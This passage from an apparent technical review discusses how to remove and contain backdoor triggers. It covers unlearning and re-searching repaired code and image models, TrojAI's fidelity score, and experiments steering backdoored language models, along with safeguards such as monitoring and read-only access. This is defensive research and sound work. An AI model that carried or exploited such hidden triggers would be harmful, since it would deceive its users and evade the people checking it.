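| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Unlearning almost eliminated the two strong triggers. UniXcoder's accuracy stayed at 65.6%, and CodeBERT's rose slightly. In code search, unlearning moved snippets with triggers from about a quarter of the way down the results to about halfway, but lowered search quality by 2.5 to 4.6 points on a 100-point measure.

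Chen and colleagues warn that unlearning protects only against triggers that the search found. An attacker who finds another trigger could still fool the repaired model almost as often as before unlearning. This limitation is serious for CodeBERT because ScanNBT found many different triggers in it.

### Searching the repaired model again

An attacker who downloads a repaired model can search it for new triggers, so a defender should do the same, even if the old triggers no longer work.

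Chen and colleagues tested the repaired code models only with triggers found before the repair. Their 1.2% figure for UniXcoder therefore shows that the model unlearned those triggers, but it could still have others. The same applies to their Activation Clustering results, since an old trigger may stop working just because the model was retrained on different data.

Tao and colleagues ran new searches on the pruned and adversarially trained models, but they don't say outright whether they did so on the hardened models. They describe the test as measuring whether the hardened model is still vulnerable, which suggests a new search. The drop from 94.99% to 26.93% would be much stronger evidence if they had confirmed that they ran one.

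A new search after the repair should use the same size limit, number of images and computing time as the original, with several starting points. The user should compare the success rate and the size of the smallest trigger that works before and after the repair. If an attacker now needs a patch four times as large, the repair has helped, even if the larger patch succeeds as often as the old one did.

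A failed search for triggers can also be misleading, because some repairs might make the model's gradients less useful for the search without removing the weakness. Testing the repaired model with triggers from related, unrepaired models is a quick check, because finding those triggers doesn't depend on the repaired model's gradients.

### Large language models

Reese and colleagues describe the complete removal of a planted backdoor as unsolved for AI models in general. TrojAI's methods could reduce the threat, but defenders could not be certain that nothing remained. The programme scored each repair with a measure called fidelity:

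$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{before}-\text{ASR}_{after}}{\text{ASR}_{before}}\times\frac{\text{ACC}_{after}}{\text{ACC}_{before}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and ACC is accuracy on clean inputs. For language models, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replaces accuracy. On this measure, Tao and colleagues' patch hardening would score about 0.70 against patches and 0 against composite triggers.

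Removing natural backdoors from a clean model does not improve a method's score on TrojAI's measure. For clean models, the organisers set the first factor to 1, so only the loss of accuracy counts. A method that removed a strong natural trigger but slightly reduced accuracy would score worse than one that did nothing. Teams competing on fidelity therefore had no incentive to work on natural backdoors.

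Tele-LoRA, one of the programme's methods for language models, runs ordinary sentences through a model and uses its activations to predict a small correction to the weights. This avoids the memory-intensive calculations of fine-tuning, but the predictor is trained on models with known planted backdoors and has had no examples of natural ones.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to turn off backdoors in running models by adding steering vectors to the models' internal activations. They tested 16 backdoored language models with up to 8 billion parameters. One vector, built from six questions that Anthropic had published for detecting sleeper agents, did no better than random vectors. No single change to the activations turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A vector built from the trigger worked better, but a user would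 not normally know the trigger.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. This is a problem for TrojAI's fidelity measure, because a model could keep its MMLU score and still write worse answers. A user who repairs a language model should compare its written output before and after the repair, on the tasks it will be used for.

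Both the TrojAI results and the steering experiment concern injected backdoors, so neither shows whether natural triggers in language models can be removed. Steering might be more practical for a natural trigger that the user has already found, because building the better vector requires the trigger. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Limiting what an output can cause

Some precautions don't require finding the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends securing the systems used to build and deploy a model, testing it with simulated attacks, and monitoring its behaviour in use. Reese and colleagues give similar advice and also recommend checking where a model came from. Securing systems and checking a model's origin help against tampering, but not against natural backdoors, which are already in the genuine model file.

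Monitoring can help if an attacker uses the same trigger repeatedly. A sudden rise in predictions of one label, or many inputs with the same unusual name or patch, is worth investigating. Defenders can also save those inputs as examples for hardening or unlearning. Monitoring is less useful when a single wrong answer can cause serious harm.

In that case, the safest approach is to limit what the model's output can do by itself. A defect detector that misses a flaw because of a variable name does much less damage if the code still has to pass other security tests and a human review. A language model that suggests deleting a database can't delete it if its account can only read the data. These limits work against injected backdoors, natural backdoors and ordinary mistakes.

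A second model can provide another check, but two models trained on the same data may fail on the same inputs, so a check that uses different information is better. For example, a sticker on a speed limit sign would not change the limit on a car's map, so the car could compare the limit it reads from the sign with the one on the map, and slow down or alert the driver if they differ.
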